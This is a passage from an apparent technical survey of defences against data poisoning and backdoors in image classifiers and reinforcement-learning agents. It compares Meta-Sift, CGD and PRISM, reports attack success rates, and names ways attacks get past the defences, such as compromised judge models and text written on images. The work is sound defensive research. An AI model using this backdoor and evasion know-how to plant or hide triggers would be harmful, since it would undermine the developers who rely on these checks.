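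The developer can't follow one record's loss for 20 epochs if an agent learns by interaction and discards its experience after each update. Poisoned data can also make up a far smaller share of the training data than the isolated portion. At TrojDRL's poisoning rate of 0.025%, an isolated 1% would be at least 97.5% clean even if it contained every poisoned state.

### Sifting out a clean subset

A developer can try to pick out samples that are almost certainly clean, rather than isolate the poisoned ones, and pass them to a defence that needs a clean set. The subset can be small but must contain almost no poisoned samples. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly defences fail when a few poisoned samples get into the clean set.

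| Defence | Poisoned samples in the clean set | Measure | Pure clean set | Contaminated clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, unlearning | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, another unlearning method | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MNTD, a detector of backdoored networks | 10 of 1,000 | Area under the curve | 0.999 | 0.628 |
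| Frequency Detector, which flags poisoned pictures | 1 of 100 | Share of poisoned pictures caught | 99.95% | 3.1% |

Human inspectors did not reach this purity. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned pictures when the attacker had changed only the labels, and 11% when the attacker had changed both label and picture. When the attacker had changed only the picture, they missed more than 86%, about as many as they would have missed by guessing. Existing automatic filters were unreliable too. When the attack consisted of deliberately mislabelled pictures, a filter that treats a low early loss as suspicious selected a set that was 69% clean, while a random draw gave 83%. This is unsurprising, since wrong labels without a trigger are hard to learn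 and so have a high loss.

Meta-Sift starts from a different observation. A network trained on clean samples predicts poisoned ones badly, because their labels or pictures don't fit what it has learned. The method therefore looks for the split of the dataset $D$ that makes one part the worst possible preparation for the other:

$$\max_{B}\sum_{z \in D\setminus B} \ell\big(\theta^*(B), z\big), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z\in B}\ell(\theta,z).$$

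Here $B$ is the part of the data used for training, $\theta^*(B)$ is the network trained on it, and $B$ must contain at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the poisoning rate. Without this limit, the formula alone wouldn't determine which part is clean. Zeng and colleagues assume that most samples are clean, which means setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.5. Certificates for offline reinforcement learning need a much tighter limit, but Meta-Sift has no proven guarantee.

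Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1, because training a network for every possible split would take far too long. A small second network of about 100 nodes computes each weight from the sample's loss. Gradient steps adjust the weights so that the heavily weighted samples train the main network and the lightly weighted ones have a high loss under it. The method repeats this with different random seeds and slightly altered copies of the images, combines the results, and keeps the same number of top-weighted samples from each class. Zeng and colleagues report that the selected sets were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks. Wei and colleagues say that filtering methods and data-free methods such as CLP work against certain attacks but often do poorly against more sophisticated ones and on other network designs.

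Meta-Sift could plausibly be adapted to a log of trajectories. The developer would train a cloned policy on part of the log and look for records whose actions it predicts badly. In a BAFFLE log, the planted actions come from an agent trained to fail, so a policy that had learned from clean records should predict them poorly. Meta-Sift judges one sample at a time, so scattering the poison over nearly every trajectory wouldn't matter. Filtering would come before any value learning, so the filter would avoid value learning's moving targets, and the developer could then train any algorithm on the selected records. These are inferences from the designs of Meta-Sift and BAFFLE.

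Splitting records by loss would probably work less well on pooled logs. Suppose 60% of the records come from a cautious driver, 30% from a fast one, and 10% are poisoned. A policy trained on the cautious driver's records would also mispredict the fast driver's, so the split might separate the two drivers. The selected subset could still be clean, but an agent trained on it would learn only one driving style. Clean records of rare situations, such as near-collisions, would tend to be rejected for the same reason. And where two actions are equally good, even a perfect predictor gives each only 50%, so a clean record has a loss of 0.69.

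The method would also need changes for continuous actions, since joint torques, for example, don't fall into classes that can be sampled equally. A cloned policy is trained without rewards, so it wouldn't help detect records in which the attacker had altered only the reward. Fine-tuning on clean records barely weakened the BAFFLE backdoors, so the developer would do better to retrain from scratch on the selected records, if enough remain.

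### A second model as the judge

The older defences did poorly in comparisons from 2025 and 2026, but those comparisons come from papers that propose rival defences. Both new defences use a vision-language model, which learns from pictures paired with text. The best known, CLIP, originally learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. It can classify a picture without further training by choosing the class name that fits it best.

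The 2025 method, CLIP-guided backdoor defence (CGD), scores every training sample twice. The first score is the loss that CLIP gives to the sample's label, which is high if the label doesn't fit the picture. The second is the suspect network's own loss after five epochs, which is low if the network has learned the sample suspiciously fast. This second score is meant to catch attacks that leave the labels correct. Xu and colleagues treat a sample as clean if its CLIP loss is outside the highest 20% and its network loss is outside the lowest 20%. They treat it as triggered if its CLIP loss is in the highest 10% or its network loss is in the lowest 10%, and set the rest aside.

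The repair then trains on the clean part, raises the loss on the triggered part, and pulls the network's predictions for the triggered pictures towards CLIP's. The last step supplies the correct classes, which the poisoned labels do not. Adding it lowered the average attack success rate from 53.5% to 0.1%. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, CGD cut the average success rate of eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. The separated clean part could also replace the clean set that other defences need. Against classic patch and blended triggers, Fine-Pruning left an attack success rate of 18.2% with this part and 21.7% with a genuine clean set equal to 5% of the data. I-BAU did worse with the separated part, leaving 25.7% compared with 16.5% with the genuine set.

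PRISM, the 2026 method, leaves the suspect network alone and checks its answers as they arrive. For each picture, the defender compares the judge's score $S$ for the class $\hat y$ that the suspect network chose with its highest score for any other class:

$$\Delta = \exp\Big(S_{\hat y} - \max_{i\neq \hat y} S_i\Big).$$

If the suspect network predicts "ship" but the judge's score for "dog" is 2 points higher, $\Delta$ is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. PRISM accepts the network's answer only if $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold for that class, and otherwise uses the judge's answer. The threshold is roughly two standard deviations below the class average, with a correction for lopsided distributions. PRISM computes the class averages from the incoming pictures and updates them only with pictures it has accepted.

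On CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced the average success rate of eleven attacks from 96.4% to 0.8% and raised accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%. With CLIP alone, the attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time, but accuracy was 86.7%. PRISM needs neither the defended model's weights nor its training data, and it took 12.5 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card.

Both papers tested their defences with a weak or compromised judge. CLIP recognises only 13.4% of the pictures in SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, where guessing would get about 10%. On SVHN, one of three attacks still succeeded 100% of the time against CGD. The other two mostly failed because CGD's second score, the suspect network's own loss, exposed them. When Xu and colleagues gave PRISM a judge with the same trigger and target class as the suspect network, the attack succeeded every time. In a similar test of CGD,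 the attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time, again because of the second score. An attacker can also mislead an uncompromised judge by writing the name of the target class on the picture. This fooled CLIP alone 60.1% of the time and PRISM 15.6% of the time.

Judging a policy's actions is harder than judging a classifier's labels, because the judge has to identify the right action and a caption describes only what a picture contains. Two Breakout screens could have the same caption even though the paddle should move left in one and right in the other. A general-purpose judge would probably rate the actions about equally, making it no more useful than CLIP was on SVHN. This is an inference, since the SVHN failure was found in tests on classifiers, not game screens. Xu and colleagues say that PRISM's safeguard weakens on specialised tasks that public models cover poorly, and that PRISM would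 need a different check for tasks such as forecasting or writing code.

Some scenes restrict what an agent should do. If a camera image shows a pedestrian in front of the car, a judge could identify the pedestrian, and a hand-written rule could forbid accelerating. This would catch only the bad actions that someone had thought to write a rule for. It would not help with Gong and colleagues' robots, whose observations are lists of positions and velocities. A judge looking at single frames would also miss a trigger made of an opponent's moves.

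False alarms also do little harm in PRISM because the judge's own label is usually right. If $\Delta$ followed a normal distribution, a threshold two standard deviations below the mean would reject about 2.3% of clean inputs. For an agent, that would be some 45 interruptions in an episode of 2,000 steps. A judge that cannot play the game could not supply a better action, so the defender would need a safe default for each interruption. Speed is less of a problem, since a robot that acts 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds per step, which is enough if it has access to a fast enough processor.

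A second policy from another supplier could judge actions directly. Two good policies often choose different actions when several are nearly equal in value, so disagreement between them would be weaker evidence of a backdoor than disagreement between two classifiers. The defender would also have to trust that the two suppliers were independent. Liu and colleagues' backdoor entered through a downloaded opponent, the kind of pre-trained component a defender might use as a judge.
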